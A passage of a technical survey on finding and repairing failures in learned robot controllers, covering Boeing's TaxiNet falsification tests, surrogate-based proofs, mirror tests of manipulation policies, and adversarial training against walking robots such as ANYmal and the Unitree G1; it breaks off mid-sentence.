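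A fix spreads because all the states that reach a leaf share its scores. Raising the brake score in the "1.5 to 3 m" leaf makes the cart brake at every distance in that range on a wet floor, although the list contained only one state. The smallest change to the scores is not always the smallest change in behaviour. The optimiser could equally well have raised the brake score in the "wet floor" leaf from 0.4 to 0.51, which is the same total change. The cart would then also brake on a wet floor when the nearest obstacle is far away, with a score of 0.71 against 0.70, so it would never hit a bed there but would also never deliver anything.

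A narrow fix is sometimes better. In another version of the block-stacking task, the loop found a single fault. Changing the leaves removed the fault but reduced successful runs from 92.0 to 77.7 percent. A penalty tree made the policy just as safe, and 92.8 percent of runs reached the goal.

### Repairing the weights of a network

In a neural network, a fix can affect many more decisions because many inputs use the same weights. Suppose a different network for the cart outputs a target speed, and its last layer multiplies the outputs of two units by weights of 0.4 and 0.45. Near a bed on a wet floor, the units output 2 and 1, so the speed is 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25 metres per second. If the limit there is 1 metre per second, the smallest correction, measured by the sum of squared changes, lowers the weights to 0.3 and 0.4. In an empty corridor, where the units output 0 and 4, the same correction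 unnecessarily slows the cart from 1.8 to 1.6 metres per second.

*Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) applies weight repair to a controller for a lower-leg prosthesis. The method changes one layer so that the outputs satisfy safety limits on a set of sample inputs. It also minimises the error on the training data, because even small weight changes can alter a network's behaviour a lot. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) adds a verifier so that the outputs also satisfy the limits for more of the inputs close to the repaired samples. The paper rejects one earlier repair technique for robots because that technique makes the network's output jump between similar inputs.

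*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) reports that the optimisation becomes difficult for robots with many inputs. In one of its experiments, the repaired controller slowed down near a forbidden region and behaved more like the original as the robot got farther away. Other repairs may break behaviour that already worked. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) gives the example of a healthcare robot that must reach a patient's bed in time. A repair may correct its routes from the kitchen but break those from the living room.

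Most methods that repair a network's weights with strong guarantees still apply to classifiers and other networks whose outputs can be judged one at a time. An image of a cat has a correct label, so the desired output is known, but the cart's decision at 2.6 metres is wrong only because of what happens over the next two seconds. If there is a finite list of actions, a program can try each alternative and follow its consequences. It can't try every steering angle or motor torque, because these have infinitely many possible values. For sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a state is safe.

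*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) extends repair to continuous motion by dividing the state space into a finite number of box-shaped cells and restricting the controller to one action per cell. If reachability analysis finds that the robot might enter an unsafe state, the program goes back one step at a time until it finds actions that keep the robot safe beyond the original point of failure. It then changes the actions in only the affected cells.

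This method repaired unsafe controllers on three continuous control tasks, including docking and driving a car. A fix applies to every state in a cell and to none outside it, so engineers know exactly which states it affects. The proof depends on the model of the robot's motion, and the replacement actions come from a finite list. An ordinary neural network, whose output can vary continuously with its inputs, has no such cells.

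## Searching for failures in simulation: Boeing's TaxiNet

Engineers can repair only the failures they know about. A policy that works from camera images has too many possible inputs to list, so engineers can run it in a simulator under many conditions and record where it fails.

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the *heading error*, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

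In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that generates test conditions, runs a simulator and checks each run against a specification. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the camera images and modelled the aircraft's movement. Boeing did not tell the team's Berkeley members which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. They later learned the training settings, trained a copy of the network and repeated the experiments with similar results. The published figures come from that copy.

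### From a rule to a score

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to "always" and "eventually", this is □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5), where CTE is the cross-track error. Many test runs started up to 8 metres off the line, so Fremont and colleagues used a weaker rule for them:

◇[0,10] □(|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line and then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds.

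VerifAI scores each run by its margin, called the *robustness*, which is negative if the run breaks the rule. At each moment the margin is 1.5 − |CTE|. As *Video2STL* (2026) explains, "and" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger. "Always" works like a long "and" and "eventually" like a long "or", so the robustness is

ρ = max over t from 0 to 10 of [min over t′ from t to 30 of (1.5 − |CTE(t′)|)]

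Here are two invented runs, with one reading every five seconds.

| Time (s) | Run A: distance (m) | Run A: margin | Run B: distance (m) | Run B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | −4.5 | 6.0 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 3.5 | −2.0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −3.5 |

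Starting the "always" part later leaves fewer moments to check, which can't lower the smallest margin. The best choice of t is therefore 10, and the robustness is the smallest margin from then on. Run A scores 0.3 and satisfies the rule. Run B reaches the line in time but drifts off again, so it scores −3.5.

With this score, falsification becomes a search for the conditions that make ρ as low as possible. A near miss scores lower than a comfortable success, so the search can try more conditions like the near miss. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) notes that the nested minimums and maximums, together with a complex simulator, make the score change abruptly and give it many local low points. Most tools therefore use search methods that do not need to calculate slopes. VerifAI offers several, from random sampling to methods that concentrate on conditions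 where earlier runs scored badly.

### Six parameters and 4,000 runs

Fremont and colleagues described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define a range of scenes and the probability of each. Their program varied six parameters:

- the aircraft's starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres either way
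- its starting direction, up to 30 degrees off the centreline
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain

The program left out rain in two thirds of the runs, and in the rest it allowed only clouds that can produce rain. An earlier version also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but the team dropped this because it had a negligible effect.

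TaxiNet satisfied the rule in 55.2 percent of more than 4,000 runs, and in 9.1 percent the aircraft left the runway. The team drew these runs at random rather than searching for low scores, so the percentages estimate a failure rate, but only for the mix of conditions in the Scenic program. The rate would be lower for an aircraft that usually begins close to the centreline at midday and higher for one that taxis mainly at dawn.

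### From failures to a cause

VerifAI stores the parameters and score of every run in a table. There were only six parameters, so the team could look for patterns by plotting the score against each one.

Nearly all the late-morning runs satisfied the rule, but TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light is dim. It performed similarly along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where typical scores fell to about −30, meaning the aircraft strayed more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed a second runway crossing the first at about 1,450 metres. In the camera images, the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings.

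The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Bright light could not explain the errors on clear afternoons, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter, so the team suspected that the shadow was causing the errors.

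To test this, they fixed the aircraft's position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day. They ran this series twice, once normally and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The score swung up and down through the afternoon only when shadows were on. The original table could not have settled the question because clear afternoons and strong shadows always occurred together in it.

To find out which component was at fault, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every run then satisfied the rule, so they concluded that the network's mistaken estimates had caused all the failures.

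This kind of fault localisation works on whole components, so it can be used even when no line of code is faulty. But the replacement removes the camera along with the network, so it can't show whether a camera in a different position would have avoided the shadow. It also tests the controller only with perfect inputs. A controller that averaged the estimates over several seconds might have coped with some of the same mistakes, in which case an engineer could fix either component.

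In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) made a similar comparison for another network that does the same task. On a grid of about a million states, they computed which starting points lead off the runway, first with the network and then with perfect estimates. The network caused additional failures mainly near the runway's edges, where an aircraft pointing outwards sees only a small part of the runway. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) varied the time of day and the clouds, and found that the evening shadow mattered little but well-lit runway markings caused failures. A diagnosis of one trained network may therefore not apply to another that does the same job.

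### Retraining, and the crossing that remained

Fremont and colleagues first retrained the network on new images drawn from the same Scenic program as the tests, keeping the number of images unchanged. They drew one set at random and another with a Halton sampler, which spreads samples evenly over the parameters. For a third, specialised set, they raised the share of images from the stretch around the crossing (1,200 to 1,600 metres) from 20 to 50 percent, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20 to 35 percent.

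| Network | Runs that satisfied the rule | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic, random images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Generic, evenly spread images | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | 86% | 0.5% |

Generic retraining made performance consistent through the day and under every type of cloud, but did not solve the problem at the crossing. The specialised network did much better there and rarely left the runway, although it still typically strayed by several metres. It did worse than both generic networks on the rest of the runway. The number of training images was fixed, so adding images of the crossing left room for fewer images of everything else.

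The team also tried adding images to the generic training set and training further. More generic images raised the success rate from 82 to 85 percent. The same number of images from the crossing alone lowered it to 73 percent. Images from conditions VerifAI had learned to associate with failure left it at 82 percent, so for the whole runway the targeted images were worse than generic ones. The comparison with generic images let the team separate the effect of the targeted images from that of having more data.

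The retraining images and the test runs came from the same range of conditions, so the improvement may not carry over to others. Within that range, 14 percent of the specialised network's runs still failed, which Fremont and colleagues called clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

### Proofs with a substitute for the camera

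A proof that TaxiNet stays on the runway needs a model of the camera's images, so later teams replaced the camera with something simpler.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz (not Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues (2021) built the image generator used in the VNN-COMP taxiway benchmark. Besides the aircraft's position and heading, the generator takes two numbers that represent other variation in the image, such as which part of a dashed line is visible. The team joined the generator to the network that estimates the aircraft's position and divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They computed the range of possible steering angles in each cell and used these ranges to track which cells the aircraft could reach. They found that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10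 degrees ends up near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only images from the generator, which was trained on images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway in X-Plane. The team left other weather and times of day to future work, so the proof does not cover the afternoon shadow. The network was also much simpler than Boeing's. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, which cut the input from 216,000 numbers to 128.

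Katz, Corso and colleagues measured how well the generator matched reality by finding the closest generated image to each training image. Even the worst match differed only slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. This suggests that the generator reproduces the conditions in the training data well, but the test can't reveal conditions missing from that data. The combined network is still a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

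The generator's two extra numbers have no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof over them covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett instead trained generators whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting. Their smallest taxiing model, with 50,000 parameters, reproduced unseen frames more accurately than the earlier generator, which has 2.76 million.

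Akinwande and colleagues tested their proof method on a car that must brake for an obstacle, replacing the camera with an existing generator of 32-by-32 grey images. The method first runs random simulations, which find most of the failures with little computation, and then uses the more computationally demanding proof only on the remaining cells. It proved 6,536 of 10,000 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, after 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors. An earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

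Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced both the camera and Boeing's network with a table of error rates. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and sorted its estimates into a few classes. For example, the network correctly classified 4,748 of the 7,035 images (67.5 percent) in which the aircraft was heading straight. They combined these rates with a simplified controller and a simplified model of the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A program calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

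The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second and gives a probability instead of a yes or no. However, it assumes that the 11,108 images are representative and that each new image is an independent draw. Suppose the network misreads 10 percent of images, and three misreadings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network misreads three particular images is 0.001. But if the same error rate comes entirely from a shadow that is present throughout one run in ten, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in one run in ten.

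*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by using a separate table for each environmental condition. The method bounds the probability of an error however the conditions change during a run, but each condition needs its own set of images. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and works out what the network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe. Someone then has to check that the real network meets those requirements.

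### Adding a mirror

Newer policies for robot arms often convert camera images directly into movements. These policies have no separate position estimate that an engineer could replace with the true value, but the engineer can still change one feature of the scene and compare the results, as Fremont and colleagues did with the shadow.

*Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested five policies on eight simulated tasks with no mirror, one upright mirror beside the workspace, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored tabletop. The starting positions were the same each time. Success without mirrors ranged from 60.8 to 72.5 percent. Averaged over the three mirror conditions, it fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points. The smallest drop was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot by calling motion tools.

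An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on two of the policies with plain panels of the same shape. They published how many runs failed only with the mirror and how many only with the panel, which lets us calculate the policies' success rates with the panels.

| Scene | WALL-OSS | Awomo-0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mirror or panel | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| One plain panel | 26% | 23% |
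| One mirror | 22% | 16% |
| Two plain panels | 34% | 39% |
| Two mirrors | 15% | 7% |

A single plain panel lowered performance nearly as much as a single mirror, so most of the drop comes from putting any panel beside the workspace, and the reflection adds little. With two mirrors, the reflections account for over a third of the drop for WALL-OSS and more than half for Awomo-0.5. Of the runs that failed only because of the mirror, 50 to 88 percent involved no contact with the mirror or the panel, so collisions don't explain all of these failures.

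The mirrored tabletop adds no obstacle, and its effects are easier to see. On three tasks, a policy called VPP2 succeeded in 98 percent of runs on the normal table and 4 percent on the mirrored one. In 96 percent of the mirrored runs, its gripper closed on nothing and lifted. This suggests the policy misjudged where the object was. Another unfamiliar surface, such as a bright pattern, might also have confused it, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

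The problem also appears outside simulation. On a real robot arm, the vision-language-action model π0.5 succeeded in 77.5 percent of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and 27.5 percent on a mirrored tabletop.

### Temporal-logic checks for a regulator

A regulator may have no access to a robot's components, its training data or even its simulator. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to check the robot from recorded runs alone. The regulator writes the rules and computes a robustness score for each run, then reports the average score, the worst score and the average score of the runs that broke the rule. The designer uses this feedback to retrain the policy.

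Sakano and colleagues tried this on a racing game and a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, with 100 simulated runs before and after retraining.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after |
|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps of leaving it | 8% | 99% |
| Game: don't accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
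| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from a nearby obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average increase in the table is 39.5 percentage points. The paper gives 43.8 because it counts the rise from 9 to 36 percent as 53 points instead of 27.

Robustness scores also show how severe each failure was. Retraining made the game policy break the track rule much less often, in only one run out of 100, but that run scored −19, as bad as the worst run before retraining. Scores for different rules are not comparable, because a speed limit and a time limit use different units.

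The experiment does not show how much the regulator's feedback helped. The first TurtleBot policy was deliberately undertrained, and the second had both a revised reward and a few hundred more training episodes. Training a policy for the same extra time with the old reward would have separated the two effects. ROVER does not search for difficult conditions. In the game, all 100 runs used the same track and surroundings and differed only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random.

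### Conditions outside the search

The main objection to testing in simulation is that a search covers only the parameters someone chose and the effects the simulator can produce. TaxiNet's six parameters did not include snow, a dirty lens or another aircraft on the runway, so the 4,000 runs did not test their effects. Similarly, benchmarks before Liu and colleagues' mirror tests varied camera angles, lighting and backgrounds but not reflections, so they could not have revealed the weakness that the mirrors exposed.

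A search can sometimes find causes that nobody listed. The shadow was not one of the six parameters, but it appeared because X-Plane draws shadows, which change with the time of day and the clouds. In a simulator without shadows, the search would not have found the problem. Such gaps in a simulator can be hard to notice. Fremont and colleagues found that X-Plane seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25 percent.

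The best way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its cases in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used VerifAI and Scenic to test a self-driving car turning right as a pedestrian hesitates while crossing. They then reproduced selected cases on a test track with a dummy pedestrian. On the track, 62.5 percent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, with one leading to a collision, and 93.3 percent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe. The simulator was therefore good for choosing which cases to try, but a safe result in simulation did not guarantee a safe one on the track. The conditions also favoured the simulator, because the team had built the simulated world from detailed scans of that same track.

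The objection also applies to the TaxiNet proofs. Katz, Corso and colleagues trained their generator on X-Plane images, so any differences between X-Plane and reality affect their proof, as do the generator's own errors. A proof does rule out failures between the tested points, which random runs can miss. But a simulator that draws the full scene is more useful for finding an unexpected cause, such as the shadow, than a generator trained on a small part of the scene.

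VerifAI set all six parameters before each run. Some disturbances are dangerous only at a particular moment, such as a push while a walking robot has one foot off the ground. A learned adversary can choose such disturbances step by step during the run.

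## Training an adversary against a walking robot's policy

Four-legged ANYmal robots from ETH Zurich helped team CERBERUS win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition in caves, tunnels and other underground sites. One of the neural networks that controlled their walking had a reputation for almost never letting them fall. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, the *adversary*, to make the robot fall. Like the TaxiNet tests, this is a form of falsification, but the adversary generates a new disturbance every 0.02 seconds instead of fixing the conditions before the run.

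The team attacked two policies. The first is a simple one that they trained with open-source code, and it receives data about the robot's body but not the ground. The second, the competition policy, also receives 208 measurements of terrain height and keeps a memory of earlier readings.

### Why random pushes miss some failures

Developers usually train walking policies with *domain randomization*, which varies the simulated surroundings, sensor noise and pushes at random. They then test the robot with more pushes. Neither step is likely to produce any particular sequence of disturbances.

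Suppose a robot can be pushed in four directions and falls only after one particular sequence of seven pushes. Seven random pushes have a 1 in 16,384 (4⁷) chance of matching that sequence, so a tester who tries 1,000 random series has about a 6 percent chance of seeing a fall. A constant push won't work either if the direction needed to topple the robot changes as it shifts its weight between its feet. Timing also seems to matter. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated ANYmal collapsed within 1.5 seconds under disturbances that recurred at regular intervals, possibly in time with its steps.

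### The adversary's reward

Shi and colleagues' adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and controls up to three kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | What it represents | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Hazardous instructions from a user or navigation software | 0.5 m/s in each direction, 0.5 rad/s when turning |
| Orientation errors | Mistakes in the robot's estimate of its own tilt | 3 degrees in the main hardware test |
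| Pushes | Collisions, loads, stumbles and slips | 100 newtons per axis for the simple policy |

In attacks on the competition policy, each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so an orientation error takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees.

The adversary learns by trial and error to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ(−1_alive + r_aux)] − λ ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞

The term 1_alive equals 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each step the robot survives. A failure is a fall or a collision of the robot's body. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The auxiliary reward is

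r_aux = c_orient g_z + c_shake(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c_torque Σⱼ relu(|τⱼ|/τ_lim,j − 1)

Here g_z measures tilt. It is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as the robot tips over. The next term grows with how fast the body rolls and pitches. The last term adds up how far each joint's torque τⱼ exceeds its limit.

These terms reward the adversary for getting close to a fall, which helps early in training, before it has caused one. With the published weights for provoking falls (0.1, 0.05 and 5), the adversary receives −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 per step while the robot stands still. If the robot tilts by 30 degrees, rolls at 2 radians per second and strains one joint 10 percent beyond its limit, the reward rises to −1 − 0.09 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.39.

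Shi and colleagues also tried the more obvious choice, the negative of the walking policy's own reward, but the adversary then made the robot walk badly without ever toppling it. A fall ends the run with a reward of zero, while bad walking keeps incurring penalties for the walking policy, so the adversary scored higher by keeping the robot upright. Removing the 1_alive term from their chosen reward also stopped the adversary from causing falls. Without the tilt and shaking terms, or without the torque term, it still succeeded, but training took 650 and 720 iterations respectively, instead of 240.

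The term with λ keeps the disturbances smooth. Without it, the adversary tends to jump between the largest positive and negative values, which real estimation errors seldom do. For layer i, ‖θᵢ‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one unit. If this sum is 3 in the first layer and 2 in the second, changing every input by up to 0.1 can change an output by at most 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. Penalising the product of these norms therefore favours adversaries whose output changes gradually.

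### Standard tests and human testers

Shi and colleagues compared the adversary with four standard tests on the simple policy, which walked over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The tests applied a constant random push, a random push every two seconds, the strongest allowed push in a random direction every two seconds, or a single random impact. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials under these tests, but the adversary toppled it every time.

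The Wilson interval for 1,000 trials without a fall puts the true fall rate below 0.4 percent. This estimate is sound for random pushes of the same kind, but it doesn't apply to pushes chosen to be harmful. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) points out that the field has no agreed standard for push tests, which makes the choice of test matter more.

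The team also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot. They could push it with a joystick and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot withstood their attacks for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five actions per second, without access to the joint readings, toppled it in 1.38 seconds, but it had already been trained on many simulated runs, so these times don't show how much effort each attack took to find.

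Controllers that don't use neural networks can have such weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot whose controller plans its movements from explicit equations of motion.

### Three degrees on the real robot

The competition policy withstood each kind of disturbance on its own, but any two together could make it fall. For the hardware test, Shi and colleagues used commands and orientation errors, because they could not reproduce the learned pushes on a real robot.

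The attack failed on both the simulated and the real ANYmal with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees. Errors of up to 3 degrees destabilised both robots, and their joints moved in similar ways. The team stopped the real robot before it hit the ground.

Shi and colleagues chose limits from experience in the field and checked the limit on orientation error with motion capture. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's estimate of its orientation was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The size of the error is therefore realistic, but the sequence may not be, because the adversary adjusts each error to the robot's current state and coordinates it with the commands. Natural errors aren't chosen this way. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such a failure in operation "non-negligible", but the test can't measure how often it would happen.

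In simulation, one adversary turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase before making it fall. This attack remains untested on hardware because the team kept its real attacks to flat ground for safety. The team also did not attack the 208 terrain measurements, even in simulation, because its method might not work with so many values at once.

### Attack, patch and re-attack

To patch the competition policy, the team kept training it in simulation and replaced the random disturbances with the adversary's 5 percent of the time. Using the adversary too often can make a policy overcautious. A newly trained adversary failed to topple the robot running the patched policy, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood this attack while an operator disturbed it further. It kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress than it had before the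 patch. In simulation, the patch changed the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 metres per second.

An experiment with the simple policy shows that training against one set of pushes can leave a robot vulnerable to others. In the first stage, an adversary that could push the simulated robot to only one side learned to topple it. The team then trained the policy further against these pushes. In the last stage, a new adversary that could push both ways toppled the retrained robot, mainly by pushing it in the direction the first adversary had not been allowed to use.

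The team had created this gap on purpose, so it knew what the second adversary should find. It then tried a version in which the policy's original training included only pushes within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight back. The first adversary found that the robot was vulnerable to leftward pushes. Patching helped against those, but a second adversary found that the robot was still vulnerable to rightward pushes. After another patch, the robot resisted pushes to both sides better. Testing the first patched policy only against the first adversary would have missed its weakness to rightward pushes.

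A newly trained adversary can also measure how strong an attack a policy can withstand. Shi and colleagues trained one against each of three policies and lowered its maximum force until the robot stayed up. A policy trained with random pushes survived stronger attacks than one trained without them, and fine-tuning against an adversary improved it further.

### What a failed search proves

A failed attack is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe than a successful attack is that it is unsafe. The adversary trained on the negative of the policy's reward never caused a fall, but an adversary with a better reward did. An engineer who had tried only the first would have wrongly concluded that the policy was safe. The failed attack on the patched competition policy is better evidence of safety, because the same method had succeeded against the original, but the adversary may still have missed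 a weakness.

Each training run also tends to settle on one kind of attack. By changing the reward weights, Shi and colleagues found two other failures: the body hitting a front leg, and a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) searches for a variety of failures instead. On a quadruped task with three parameters and a limit of 30 tests, its method found a wider range of failures than random sampling or a competing search method. Its model of the results showed two symmetric groups of failures, which differed in sideways speed and turning rate. These results come from only two repetitions. The method also chooses conditions for a whole run rather than a disturbance at each step.

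### Humanoids and selective attacks

In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Their adversary can alter sensor readings, the policy's actions and the motors' response. It can also scale or shift the whole terrain map, so it can attack the robot's view of the ground with only two numbers.

Penalizing the adversary for each step on which it intervenes makes it save its attacks for vulnerable moments, such as the transition from flat ground to stairs. Policies trained against constant attacks became too cautious and performed worse when undisturbed. When the penalty was very high, the adversary attacked too rarely for the policy to learn much.

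The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Selective adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Random and learned disturbances had the same size limits, so the difference lies in how the adversary chose and timed them.

On the real robot, the adversarially trained policy did better on all five types of terrain. It succeeded in 84 percent of trials on stairs and 90 percent on slopes, compared with 47 and 54 percent for the policy trained on random disturbances. The paper reports 50 trials per terrain, which could only give multiples of 2 percent, so some figures or the number of trials must be wrong. An earlier version, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), reports similar results from 20 trials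 per terrain, including 85 and 45 percent on stairs. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Disturbances can depend on the robot's state without a trained adversary. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) generates such disturbances using a neural network with new random weights for each simulated walk. This avoids training a second policy, but nothing directs the disturbances towards the robot's weaknesses.

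### When the attacker is a person

Different disturbances are realistic if someone has broken into the robot's software. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write attacks and defences for a simulated G1 over eight rounds. The defending agent could filter the data reaching the walking policy but could not retrain it.

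In one attack, a false tilt reading grew gradually and made the robot fall. The defender lowered the largest tilt its filter accepted from 20 to 12.6 degrees, and the robot then completed two of three runs. Later attacks kept other false readings just below the filter's thresholds. Over the eight rounds, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 90 runs against attacks that could stop it without the defense. An intruder can send a tilt reading that is wrong by 12 degrees, an error that would be extreme for ANYmal's estimator on a flat floor.

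### Guarantees against every disturbance

A proof could rule out every sequence within the chosen limits, including those that an adversary fails to find. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, define the safety of a state x by

V(x) = min{g(x), maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d))}

where g is negative in failed states, u is the robot's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. V is the smallest safety margin along the way if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbance is always the worst one allowed. If V(x) is zero or above, the robot has a way to avoid failure whatever the disturbance does within its limits.

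Oh and colleagues used this function to build a filter that corrects unsafe actions. For a simulated quadruped whose state has 36 dimensions, they approximated V with neural networks trained against an adversary. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38 percent with an older type of filter and in 16 percent with no filter. With an exact V, the older filter would also have kept the robot safe from any safe starting state, so its failures suggest that approximation errors matter. The proof doesn't cover the approximation, and 50 safe trials out of 50 are compatible with a true safety rate as low as 93 percent.

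*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a stability certificate together with the walking policy. The certificate measures the distance between two nearby motions, and training penalises the policy when that distance does not shrink fast enough. In a handstand test, the robot trained this way stayed close to its starting point, while robots trained with three other methods drifted away. The theory assumes bounded disturbances and smooth equations of motion, but a walking robot's speed changes abruptly each time a foot hits the ground.

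## Diagnosing a failed sensor from outside a walking policy

Shi and colleagues made ANYmal lose its balance partly by feeding its policy false tilt readings. A broken sensor can also produce false readings, and the robot's owner may be unable to retrain the policy or even see its weights. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tried to find and correct such faults using only the policy's inputs and outputs.

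The policy, from *One Policy to Run Them All* (Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues, 2024), is a single neural network that learned to walk on 16 simulated robots, from small quadrupeds to humanoids, and has since walked on three real quadrupeds. Fifty times a second, it takes in the joint angles and speeds, the foot contacts, the robot's rate of rotation and the direction of gravity, and outputs a target position for each joint. Ziegler and colleagues ran it with unchanged weights on a simulated Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 12 joints. A constant error of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) per second in the gyroscope's turning rate stopped it from walking properly in all 16 episodes.

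A developer can train a policy to handle missing sensors, as *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) does, although that policy still performs much worse without its joint sensors. Someone who has only the finished policy needs another approach.

### A gait plus corrections

A walking robot repeats almost the same leg movements with every stride and adjusts them when it tilts or slips. Ziegler and colleagues built their surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the policy, around this structure. For each joint it predicts

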